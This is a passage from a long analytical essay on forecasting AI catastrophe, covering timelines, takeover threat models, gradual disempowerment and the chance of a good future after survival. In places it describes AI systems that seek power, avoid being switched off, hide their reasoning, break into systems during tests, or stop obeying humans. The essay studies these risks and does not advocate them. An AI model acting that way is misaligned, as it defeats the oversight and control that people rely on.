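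MIRI's forecast is conditional, which readers often miss. MIRI also believes that governments can prevent the catastrophe if they act aggressively enough. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 95% if companies build superintelligence with current methods. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that they will, the risk from this source is 57%. If she expects a treaty to lower that chance to 20%, the risk is 19%. Two people can agree with MIRI about the technology and still have very different p(doom)s because they disagree about what governments will do.

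MIRI was unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still 20 years away. Its view of the order of events depends less on these dates than on its claim that AI won't stay at human level for long. Its reasons are that computers are faster than brains, people can give an AI more computing power by adding chips, and an AI can help to improve itself. MIRI's example is AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of the board game Go and surpassed every human player in three days.

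Go is an unusually favourable case, because the rules are fixed and a program can play millions of games against itself. An AI can't practise governing a country that way. But if MIRI is even roughly right, an AI that could defeat humanity would come soon after one that could help a terrorist make a novel weapon, perhaps months later.

### Gowers works through the arguments

Timothy Gowers came to the subject more recently than these specialists and describes himself as far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. Until this year he worried more about climate change. Then Jacob Tsimerman, a fellow Fields medallist, gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety and asked Gowers to advise a new institute. Tsimerman argued that if mathematicians could reduce the risk of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

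Gowers thinks of the debate as having layers. The bottom layer consists of the objections that occur to people when they first hear about extinction risk, the next consists of the standard replies, and the one above that consists of the replies to those. He admits that until recently his own objections came from the bottom layer. In January 2025, he had a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky that was never released. His main argument was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill everyone, and he doubted that AI had wants.

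One standard reply, which appears in Carlsmith's paper, is that an AI doesn't need hatred or any other feeling to be dangerous, because planning towards almost any objective gives it some reason to gain power and avoid being switched off. Similarly, a chess program has no feelings about its queen, but it defends the queen because losing it makes winning harder. Barak's bounded misalignment is a possible answer to this reply, since a model whose aims stay tied to the task in front of it has little use for power that lasts beyond the task. Irving would probably respond that people are giving AI longer tasks, and that models are getting better at hiding their reasoning.

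The disagreement has moved from what an AI "wants", which is hard even to define, to whether its aims stay tied to its tasks as it becomes more capable. Researchers can look for evidence about that, but the 2026 break-ins don't settle the question. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (2026) calls these incidents a real-world preview of losing control. But they happened during tests, and a model that goes too far in a hacking exercise may be an example of what Barak means by bounded.

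Gowers found some aspects of the Hugging Face incident disturbing once he had read about it in detail. He also read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book making MIRI's case, within 24 hours, and thought it better than he had expected. He had avoided it partly because he feared what he would have to do if it convinced him, which shows that people can have motives for low estimates as well as high ones. He observes that a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme position in some circles, and wonders how someone who believed it could look his small grandson in the face without trying to reduce the risk.

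### How the date of powerful AI changes the order

The order of the dangers depends heavily on when AI becomes capable enough to take over. In an invented example, the chance of a catastrophic act of misuse is 0.5% every year, and there is a single 20% chance of losing control when superhuman AI arrives. If the misuse happens first, it ends the story:

| Superhuman AI arrives after | Misuse happens first | Loss of control |
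|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| 20 years | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 50 years | 22.2% | 15.6% |

Someone who expects superhuman AI in 50 years would name misuse as the greater danger, and someone who expects it in two years would name loss of control, even though they agree about how dangerous each is. The example leaves out that extra decades would give researchers more time to reduce the 20% and governments more time to build defences against misuse.

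In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved sharply towards the top row. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI will probably reach what they call "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that level, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, and takeover becomes possible a year or so after AI replaces human researchers, the "long-run" danger is only two or three years away.

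Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates that if this acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

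The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not be typical of research. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

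The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times in one year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an easier milestone, the automation of software engineering, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress in November as much as the group now thinks it is. Such a large error over three months makes the model a poor guide to the next twelve. But the model underestimated the speedup, and the group's simpler calculations, which mostly extend recent trends, also point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

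Faster AI research need not lead to disaster, and forecasters disagree more about whether it would than about how fast research will become. In a pilot survey published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. That would mean a two-year period with as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, measured by growth in "effective compute", which combines larger amounts of computing power with better algorithms.

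The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When the forecasters imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the specialists' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. Most of the gap closed, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimates.

The forecasters also considered four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 or a year in which the world's energy use doubled or halved. The specialists' median estimates were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they imagined progress becoming three or even ten times as fast, but they still disagreed. The specialists generally assumed that such fast progress would mean AGI. The superforecasters were divided about that, and expected physical obstacles and human intervention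 to prevent the worst effects.

The survey had only 18 respondents, whose answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so it can't establish the probability of any outcome. It also took place before most of the past year's progress. METR's later doubling doesn't show that the specialists were right, because it concerns one company's benchmark results, while the survey question was about a tripling of effective compute. But the survey explains why news of faster research may not change many minds about loss of control. A sceptic can accept that AI will replace researchers in 2027 and still believe that factories, laws and armed forces will change much more slowly.

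### Losing control without a takeover

Carlsmith, Irving and MIRI are mainly worried about AI systems that work against people. Humans could also lose control gradually, by handing over decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in detail in 2025 that this could happen, and called it "gradual disempowerment".

AI would make a coup easier because those in power would need other people less. For the same reason, it could weaken ordinary people's influence without a coup. If AI does most of the work and its owners pay most of the tax, a government has less reason to keep its citizens content. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a ministry that checks every AI recommendation may fall far behind. Each decision to delegate can be sensible, but after enough of them, people might formally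 remain in charge of an economy and a state that they don't understand and couldn't run without AI.

Monitoring offers little protection against this kind of loss of control, because every AI may be doing the job it was given, leaving nothing to report. Solving alignment might even speed it up, since people delegate more to systems they trust. Barak is wary of giving more control even to a "good" AI, and doesn't consider a future under AI control a good one, however comfortable people are. He does think a democratic government will have to respond if AI causes economic pain for most voters. That is a safeguard while elections still decide who governs, but it is less useful against a loss of influence that voters find pleasant.

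Gradual disempowerment is also hard to include in a forecast. Carlsmith's 5% leaves out the purely peaceful version, because one of his premises requires AI systems to seek power in unintended ways and do at least a trillion dollars of damage. Christiano's 22% is for AI takeover, so it may also leave out some of these cases. Stix and colleagues exclude disempowerment from their study because its nature is so uncertain. A forecaster who adds up the usual estimates for misuse, war and takeover could easily give gradual disempowerment no probability.

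Someone could reasonably call gradual disempowerment either the earliest form of loss of control or the last. People are already delegating to AI, but the point at which they could no longer reverse this might be decades off, and nobody may notice when it passes. That point is the date that matters for a forecast, because humanity can still change its mind until then.

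## The chance of a good future once the transition is survived

People could keep control of AI throughout the transition and still end up with a bad future. A dictator might rule the world permanently, or a few people might own all the machines while everyone else stayed poor. P(good | survival) is the chance of a better outcome if humanity survives the transition. Forecasters seldom state it directly. Most available figures are for related but different probabilities, such as the 69% chance, implied by Paul Christiano's estimates, of an undamaged future if AI doesn't take over.

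The chance of a good future given survival depends partly on which kinds of world are more likely to survive. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or reckless. A careful world has a 95% chance of surviving and, if it does, an 80% chance of a good future. For a reckless world, the figures are 50% and 40%. A world that survives is therefore more likely to be careful than reckless, so P(good | survival) is 66% rather than 60%, the simple average of 80% and 40%.

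If someone could prevent every disaster, most of the worlds they rescued would be reckless, and only 44% of them would go on to a good future. Forethought argues that preventing extinction is worth less than it first appears, because a world that needs saving is more likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable later.

### Hopes for wiser machines

Mo Gawdat expects 12 to 15 bad years and thinks the AI race that causes them will also end them. In Digital Disruption's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, he describes two "dilemmas". The first is an arms race in which every country and company hurries because it fears losing its position to a rival with better AI, and whoever gets ahead uses the advantage against the others. The second comes when AI is so good at war that a general without it can't respond in time. Everyone then has to hand decisions over to AI,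 and people are no longer involved in making them.

Gawdat calls that handover "the moment of our salvation", though most people would regard it as the moment of greatest danger. He blames the world's troubles on leaders who are clever enough to gain power but not to talk to their enemies. In his view, intelligence brings order to a universe that tends towards disorder, and the highest intelligence does so with the least waste. War wastes lives and resources, so Gawdat expects that an AI army ordered to kill a million people would find the order stupid and settle the dispute with the other side's AI in a microsecond. He also expects energy and production to eventually cost almost nothing, so that everyone would have plenty.

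Gawdat's argument is weakest in its step from efficiency to kindness. What counts as waste depends on the goal. A factory farm wastes very little, but it is not kind to its chickens. Two AIs might well avoid a war by striking a bargain, but that bargain might leave humans out. Gawdat also says that intelligence is neither good nor bad in itself, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that superior intelligence is altruistic by definition. He admits that he is offering a conviction, and that anyone who claims to know the future is too arrogant.

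His dates also vary. He puts the second dilemma 12 to 15 years away, but later in the same interview he expects the complete handover in five to seven years, or 12 at most. In his account the handover ends the bad years, so they could last less than half as long under the shorter estimate as under the longer one. He thinks people can also make those years shorter or milder, perhaps through a treaty. According to Gizmodo, he wants governments to regulate how people use AI, not how they design it, just as the law punishes murder with a hammer but doesn't tell toolmakers how to make hammers.

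In Gawdat's good future, humans have given up control, possibly for ever. If the change is permanent, this future doesn't count as survival in the sense used here, and his optimism is little help in estimating P(good | survival). He seems rather pessimistic about futures in which people stay in charge.

Ben Goertzel argues that a well-designed, compassionate AI would probably stay compassionate. He doesn't rely on intelligence alone to make it kind. His mathematical argument, which he described to Shapira as "reasonably rigorous", uses theorems about fixed points, which are states that a process leaves unchanged. Some fixed points also attract nearby states, and Goertzel wants developers to start the AI close enough to a compassionate one to be drawn towards it. He can show that the compassion would probably last only for systems well above human ability.

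He has also tried and failed to show that an AI which starts out nasty would become compassionate. He thinks this may be true, but says he hasn't found even a "rigorous just-so story" that convinces him.

Goertzel can't show that a hostile superintelligence would reform, and the chance of a good future depends heavily on whether it would. Suppose a compassionate start leads to a good future 90% of the time, and the first superintelligence has an even chance of starting that way. If 80% of hostile ones would reform, the overall chance of a good future is 85%. If only 10% would, it is 50%. One reason to expect few to reform is that a hostile superintelligence could test changes to its code and reject any that threatened its goals, just as Goertzel expects a benevolent one to do. Shapira raised this worry with him, suggesting that early systems might settle on something horrible for humans.

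Goertzel judges the chance that an AI will start out compassionate by comparing building one to bringing up children. He reports that his three grown-up children are "pretty nice people". Shapira replies that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion was there from birth. Goertzel accepts that the capacity is innate in children and that an AI's designers would have to build it in. He considers this a major feat of engineering, but no harder than others that people have managed. He worries instead about getting money for it, since companies and governments fund work that serves profit and national security.

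This also weakens his reply to the "orthogonality thesis", the idea that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goals. Goertzel thinks the thesis is probably true in principle but misleading, because what matters is which minds people build, and they won't pick one at random. But by his own account, the mainstream industry is not building the compassionate kind. His hopes for the period after superintelligence therefore depend on who wins the race to build it, which takes place during the years he fears most. A forecaster who shares his views should give a much higher P(good | survival) after a cooperative transition than after an arms race.

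### How much of the possible value

In medieval myth, Cockaigne was a land where everyone stayed young and had as much food and sex as they liked. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, William MacAskill suggests that medieval peasants would probably see today's rich countries as Cockaigne, although these countries are very far from perfect. He thinks what we would call utopia could fall just as far short of the best future people could achieve. Gawdat's age of plenty might be one such utopia.

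*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a collection of essays, two of them written with Fin Moorhouse, argues that the best futures are a narrow target and that people in the future are unlikely to aim at it. One reason to think the target is narrow is that the value of a future may be the product of several factors. Suppose there are five, including how fairly a society shares power, how it treats animals and how it treats any digital minds. A society that scores 70% on each achieves only 17% of the possible value (0.7⁵). If it scores 100% on four and 5% on the last, it achieves 5%, however pleasant life is for most of its citizens.

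How many futures count as good depends on one's moral views. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a view "fussy" if few futures come close to the best by its standards. Someone who thinks that twice as many happy lives are twice as good will be fussy about what people do with other galaxies, because nearly all the room for those lives is there. A standard that a just and happy Earth would satisfy is much easier to meet.

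In MacAskill's main example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and would then achieve 10% of the best feasible value. Removing all risk to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 90% of that value in the 80% of cases where humanity survives, a gain of 72%. The second problem is 36 times as large. Writing S for the chance of survival and F for the share of value achieved after it, the ratio is:

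S × (1 − F) / ((1 − S) × F)

The top three rows below are Forethought's own examples, and the bottom three apply the same formula to other opinions:

| Chance of survival | Value achieved after survival | Size of the flourishing problem relative to the survival problem |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 50% | 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.4 |

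The two problems are the same size when S equals F. MacAskill concedes that his argument fails for people with a very high p(doom), but if they accept his 10% for F, their p(doom) has to be above 90%. Even Geoffrey Irving's 50% chance that everyone dies would leave flourishing as the larger problem. The argument is more vulnerable to doubts about the 10%. Someone who thinks a surviving civilisation would achieve 90% of the possible value can conclude that survival is the larger problem without being any more pessimistic about survival.

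MacAskill cites three estimates to support a high chance of survival: a Metaculus forecast of about 4% for extinction this century, a superforecaster survey's 1% for extinction, and the philosopher Toby Ord's 16% for existential catastrophe. The first two leave out part of the risk he means, because they cover only extinction and he also counts a bloodless takeover by a valueless superintelligence as a failure to survive.

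He thinks the strongest objection is that nobody knows whether people today can do much about flourishing. In his main example, working on flourishing would lose its advantage over working on survival if the same effort removed 36 times as large a share of the survival problem. He replies that AI safety also looked hopeless a decade ago, and suggests starting with the risk of human power grabs, the values that developers give AI, the rights of digital beings and how space is governed.

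MacAskill argues that flourishing is neglected compared with survival. Americans together would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point chance of everyone dying, he writes, but few people would pay much to stop their distant descendants from making a subtle moral mistake. This partly answers a reader who objected that the people building AI are surely aiming at flourishing already. MacAskill accepts that people also have ordinary reasons to put survival first, such as not wanting their families to die, but he leaves them out of his calculation, which concerns only the long-term future.

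William MacAskill suggests aiming for "viatopia", a state in which society can steer itself towards a near-best future. He prefers this to a blueprint for the best future because he thinks we have almost no idea what that future would look like. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. Viatopia may also be easier to forecast than the best future, since forecasters could judge whether society had reached it without first agreeing on the ideal world.

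An expected value of 10% is not enough to determine P(good | survival), which also depends on how value is distributed across surviving futures. Every surviving future could achieve 10% of the possible value, or one in ten could achieve all of it and the rest nothing. If "good" means at least half the possible value, P(good | survival) is zero in the first case and 10% in the second.

### Putting a number on it

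In April 2023, Colbourn (2023), in *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, what they expected to happen if AGI didn't end in disaster. David Johnston replied within an hour with a short calculation:

0.99 × 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.45

The 99% is the chance that people keep preferring AI they can control and invest at least a common-sense amount in controlling it. He meant the amount that recent experience would suggest, which he thought was less than a careful assessment of the uncertainty would justify. The 65% is the chance that this investment is enough, because AI never changes suddenly in a way that breaks the methods of control. The 70% is the chance that "AI-enhanced human politics" then produces an acceptable outcome.

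The first two factors give a 64% chance of keeping control. The third, 70%, is the closest to P(good | survival), but not quite the same, because political failure could also kill everyone. If wars that humanity didn't survive accounted for 10 of the 30 percentage points of political failure, P(good | survival) would be 70 / 90, or 78%.

Johnston's 45% excludes another route to success that he mentioned, in which control proves harder but people invest more and manage it anyway. The figure therefore does not imply that he put the chance of a bad outcome at 55%. If the extra investment always worked and politics then went well 70% of the time, this route would add 24 points, for a total of 69%. He gave this route less weight than the main one but did not assign it a probability, and he asked readers not to take his probabilities too seriously.

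Colbourn disputed the 65%. He thought people could control AI only because it was still weaker than they were, and he took the tricks that got around GPT-4's safeguards as a sign that control would break down, with or without a sudden change. Johnston answered that GPT-4 was easier to control than older, weaker chatbots, and he expected control methods to keep up. This exchange is now more than three years old. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 somewhat support Colbourn's view, though they were far from the general breakdown of control he feared.

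Matthew Barnett, who gave a single-digit percentage chance to a sudden takeover that kills everyone, described a good outcome in which governments regulate AI before it becomes dangerous, companies spend billions on safety, and most AI systems end up only slightly misaligned. Competition then pushes people to automate nearly every job, including management. Humans retire on generous welfare payments, better off than in 2023, while AI systems effectively run the world.

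A month earlier, Barnett had described what he considered the most typical path to doom, which begins in much the same way. People retire and hand over power to AI systems that are almost aligned, and the systems' values then drift until the systems decide to stop listening to humans. He called this "somewhat likely", but thought people might use AI to foresee the problem and avoid it. Shortly after the transition, a forecaster might therefore be unable to tell whether people's comfortable retirement would lead to a good future or a bad one.

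Another way to approach the conditional is to suppose that things have gone well and ask why. Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* is a prediction market on that question, in which people bet play money on a list of reasons that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote. The prices have moved a good deal. The table compares some of them from when *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* had 559 traders with those from when it had 593:

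| Reason for an okay outcome | 559 traders | 593 traders |
|---|---|---|
| A fairly simple training method makes AI reliably kind | 17% | 19% |
| Progress is gradual enough for people to experiment safely | 8% | 18% |
| Alignment is easier than Yudkowsky predicts | 15% | 9% |
| AI solves alignment for us | 13% | 9% |
| Humanity delays AI and makes a desperate effort on alignment | 5% | 6% |
| A worldwide halt gives people time to enhance themselves | 7% | 3% |
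| Something not on the list | 8% | 16% |

The price of gradual progress more than doubled, but the top four rows together rose only from 53% to 55%. In all four, the problem proves manageable without a heroic effort. The two rows that involve a long delay fell from 12% to 9%.

A delay could be likely to work and still account for a small share of the good outcomes, because governments probably won't try it. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a worldwide halt, which would succeed nine times out of ten, and a separate 30% chance that alignment is easy. The halt would then account for only 13% of the good outcomes.

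The prices also don't measure how likely a good outcome is. Two people could agree on every price even if one gave a good outcome a 1% chance and the other gave it 90%. Yudkowsky warned that listing 15 ways for things to go well, without listing all the ways for them to go badly, can make success sound more likely than it is.

Manifold defines "okay" as at least 20% of the best attainable value, with nobody now alive dying or suffering another awful fate. The average surviving future in MacAskill's example reaches only 10%, so it would not count as okay. One trader thought reaching 20% was by far the hardest part, much harder than alignment. Others pointed out that the reasons listed in the market overlap and that people would argue about which one had come true. A trader with a large position on a new kind of AI said he bets mainly to bring ideas to the attention of influential people. The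 usual objection that nobody can collect winnings after the end of the world is weaker here, because the market assumes the world didn't end.

### What forecasters expect AI to bring

To measure P(good | survival), a survey would have to define a good future, set a date and ask respondents to assume that humanity survives. The large surveys have asked related questions instead.

In April and May 2026, members of the LEAP panel judged how AI would affect the United States overall in the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected this effect to be somewhat or very positive. Most experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems (72.7%) and making difficult decisions (58.3%), but 68.4% thought it would make them worse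 at forming meaningful relationships. The public largely agreed about relationships but was much less hopeful about problem solving and decisions.

These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. If every expert were 55% confident of a positive effect, the share expecting one would be 100%. The answers may also have little to do with life after the transition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this around 2050 if it happened at all. The 20-year period ends in 2046, so a typical expert was probably thinking mainly of AI weaker than AGI.

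The panel's ninth wave dealt with major risks, and the tenth, in June and July, turned to benefits. Forecasters considered a slow scenario and a rapid one, in which AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans on intellectual and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives these median expert forecasts:

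| Measure | Recent figure | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years (2023) | 85 years | 95 years |

The experts expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, up from about 2% in recent decades. At 5% a year, an economy doubles in about 14 years rather than 35. They expected developing economies to grow at close to 6%, not much above the 4.4% of 2025. Some forecasters feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off poor countries' usual way out of poverty. Many also doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be a key factor in cutting deaths from disease in the near term, because these deaths occur mainly where health systems are poor.

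These gains would be enormous, but modest next to Gawdat's world of nearly free energy or Goertzel's hope of curing ageing. The experts also gave a one-in-ten chance of larger gains, with advanced economies growing by at least 10% in 2050.

The panel expected almost no change in happiness. When pollsters ask people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, the average is 5.44, and most of the panel's median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whether progress was slow or rapid. Forecasters noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor Covid-19 had moved the global figure much. Some thought the new wealth would not be widely shared, or that AI could cause a "crisis in human purpose". But people rate their lives against the best life they can imagine, and the life they imagine may get better as their circumstances do, so lives could improve even if the average score stays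 flat. A forecaster who defines "good" by health and wealth will therefore give a much higher P(good | survival) than one who wants people to be more satisfied.

The tenth wave's forecasts are also conditional on a speed of progress, not on survival, and medians are a poor guide to disasters. An expert who gave a 5% chance of extinction before 2100 could still have a median forecast of 95 years for life expectancy, because the other 95% of her forecast would largely determine the median.

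The closest thing to a direct answer is three years old. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results from 2,704 answers:

| Long-run effect | Median | Mean |
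|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (people soon flourish far more than before) | 10% | 23% |
| More good than bad | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (for example, humanity dies out) | 5% | 9% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 68% of the researchers thought good effects more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. The median probability given to extremely good effects fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2023. The group ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon".

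If "extremely bad" is taken to mean that humanity doesn't survive, the means give a rough P(good | survival). The other four effects add up to 91%, and the two good ones to 52%:

P(good | survival) = 52 / 91 = 57%

Counting only extremely good effects as "good" gives 23 / 91, or 25%. Both figures are shaky. Some researchers may have put a permanent dictatorship under "extremely bad", but it counts as survival here, and including it among the surviving futures would lower both figures. The question was also about the effect of AI rather than the state of the world, so a future better than the present could still belong in the "more bad than good" row if the researcher thought humanity would have done even better without AI.

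## What surveys and forecasting panels say about causes and dates

The AI Impacts survey measured how hopeful AI researchers were about the long run, but its "extremely bad" category could include anything from a plague in 2028 to an AI takeover in 2200. Judging whether people or AI systems are the more urgent danger requires forecasts that specify both a cause and a date, and the main panels have concentrated on either causes or dates.

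### When a global catastrophe might come

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt mainly with dates. The panel is large for this field. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and elsewhere. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part when the panel began.

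The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a global catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies. Forecasters answered once for a world of slow progress, in which AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and once for the rapid scenario that the tenth wave also used. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
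|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Each figure includes the ones above it, so subtraction gives the risk that each period adds. For rapid progress, it comes to:

| Period | Added risk in points | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 2031 to 2050 | about 4 | 0.20 |
| 2051 to 2100 | about 5 | 0.10 |

A tenth of the risk up to 2100 comes before 2031, and half comes after 2050. Because the first period is short, its risk per year is about the same as in the 2030s and 2040s, and twice as high as in the second half of the century.

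The subtraction is approximate because the median expert for one date may not be the median expert for another. Suppose three experts put the risk by 2050 at 1%, 5% and 8%, and the risk by 2100 at 10%, 6% and 30%. The medians are 5% and 10%, a difference of 5 points. But the individual experts' estimates rise by 9, 1 and 22 points, and the median of those increases is 9.

Even as a rough guide, the figures fit badly with the idea of a few dangerous years followed by lasting safety. Someone who expected that would put almost no risk after 2050. A forecaster who expects one dangerous decade without knowing which one would also spread the risk across the century. But she has less reason to do so in the rapid scenario, where AI equals the best humans by 2030. The danger could still peak soon after 2030, since the second period is 20 years long and the medians don't show whether most of its 4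 points fall early or late in that period.

The medians give even less information about cause. An expert could estimate 5% by 2050 because of the risk of engineered plagues or the risk of a takeover. The question also excludes any takeover or dictatorship that kills fewer than a tenth of humanity.

The institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher under rapid progress, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is 12.5. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The ratio doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because a world with rapid progress may also have weaker regulation or fiercer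 competition.

It would be a mistake to quote the 10% as the panel's overall forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts' figures from the same wave of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, without attaching a scenario. A mixture of 75% slow progress and 25% rapid progress would produce almost exactly these numbers:

By 2030: 0.75 × 0.08% + 0.25 × 1% = 0.31%

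By 2050: 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%

This shows how much the experts' estimates depend on the speed of AI progress. It doesn't prove that they give rapid progress a 25% chance, because progress could also fall between the two scenarios. The rapid column is the more relevant one for a reader persuaded by the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027, and the slow column for one who expects AI to stall.

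The panel also estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Under rapid progress, the median expert put it at 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent, and the median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave it a smaller share thought the other dangers were substantial on their own. Part of this disagreement is about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. If a nuclear war began after an AI system misread a radar signal, some would count it as an AI catastrophe and others as a nuclear war.

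### Smaller disasters

Experts and superforecasters on the panel consider a much smaller disaster more likely than not. The median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters tend to be less worried than experts about extinction, but they were slightly more worried about this smaller disaster.

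Both groups gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031, though a product of medians may differ from the median of the experts' own combined forecasts.

The panel ranked infrastructure errors and cyberattacks as the most likely causes, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation.

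This is weak evidence that misuse dominates. Cyberattacks are usually misuse, but infrastructure errors and transport accidents can happen without a malicious person or an AI that has escaped control. For instance, an AI that a power company uses to balance its grid might misjudge demand during a heatwave and cut off power to hospitals. A forecaster who divided all AI risk between misuse and loss of control would leave out one of the panel's two most common answers.

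A global catastrophe would probably have different causes from most accidents, which end once the plane has crashed or engineers have restored the power. To kill a tenth of humanity, the harm has to keep spreading while people try to stop it, as a pathogen or a hostile AI might.

The panel was much more confident about ordinary crime. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the figure for 2022. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. Many forecasters expected deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the increase. Misuse comes first if fraud counts, but someone who fears an early takeover can accept that and keep the same forecasts about extinction.

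### Democracies and governments

In the ninth wave, experts also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which rates countries on how democratic they are, classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected the number to stay at about two through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance of four or more, and a 5% chance of five or more.

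The 25% forecast for a serious loss of democracy is five times the median expert's 5% for an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050, and it covers ten fewer years. Whether the loss of democracy is also the greater threat to a good future depends on how long it would last. Countries have recovered from authoritarian rule before, and the panel did not forecast whether AI would make recovery impossible. The question also doesn't require AI to cause the loss. In a world of rapid AI progress, elected leaders could still dismantle the courts for reasons that have little to do with AI, though forecasters with high estimates pointed to better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

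Governments might also step in before things go badly wrong. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, but it shows that an alarmed government can act quickly. Forecasters who expected later restrictions argued that companies' own restraint takes the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

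### Twenty-four risks over five years

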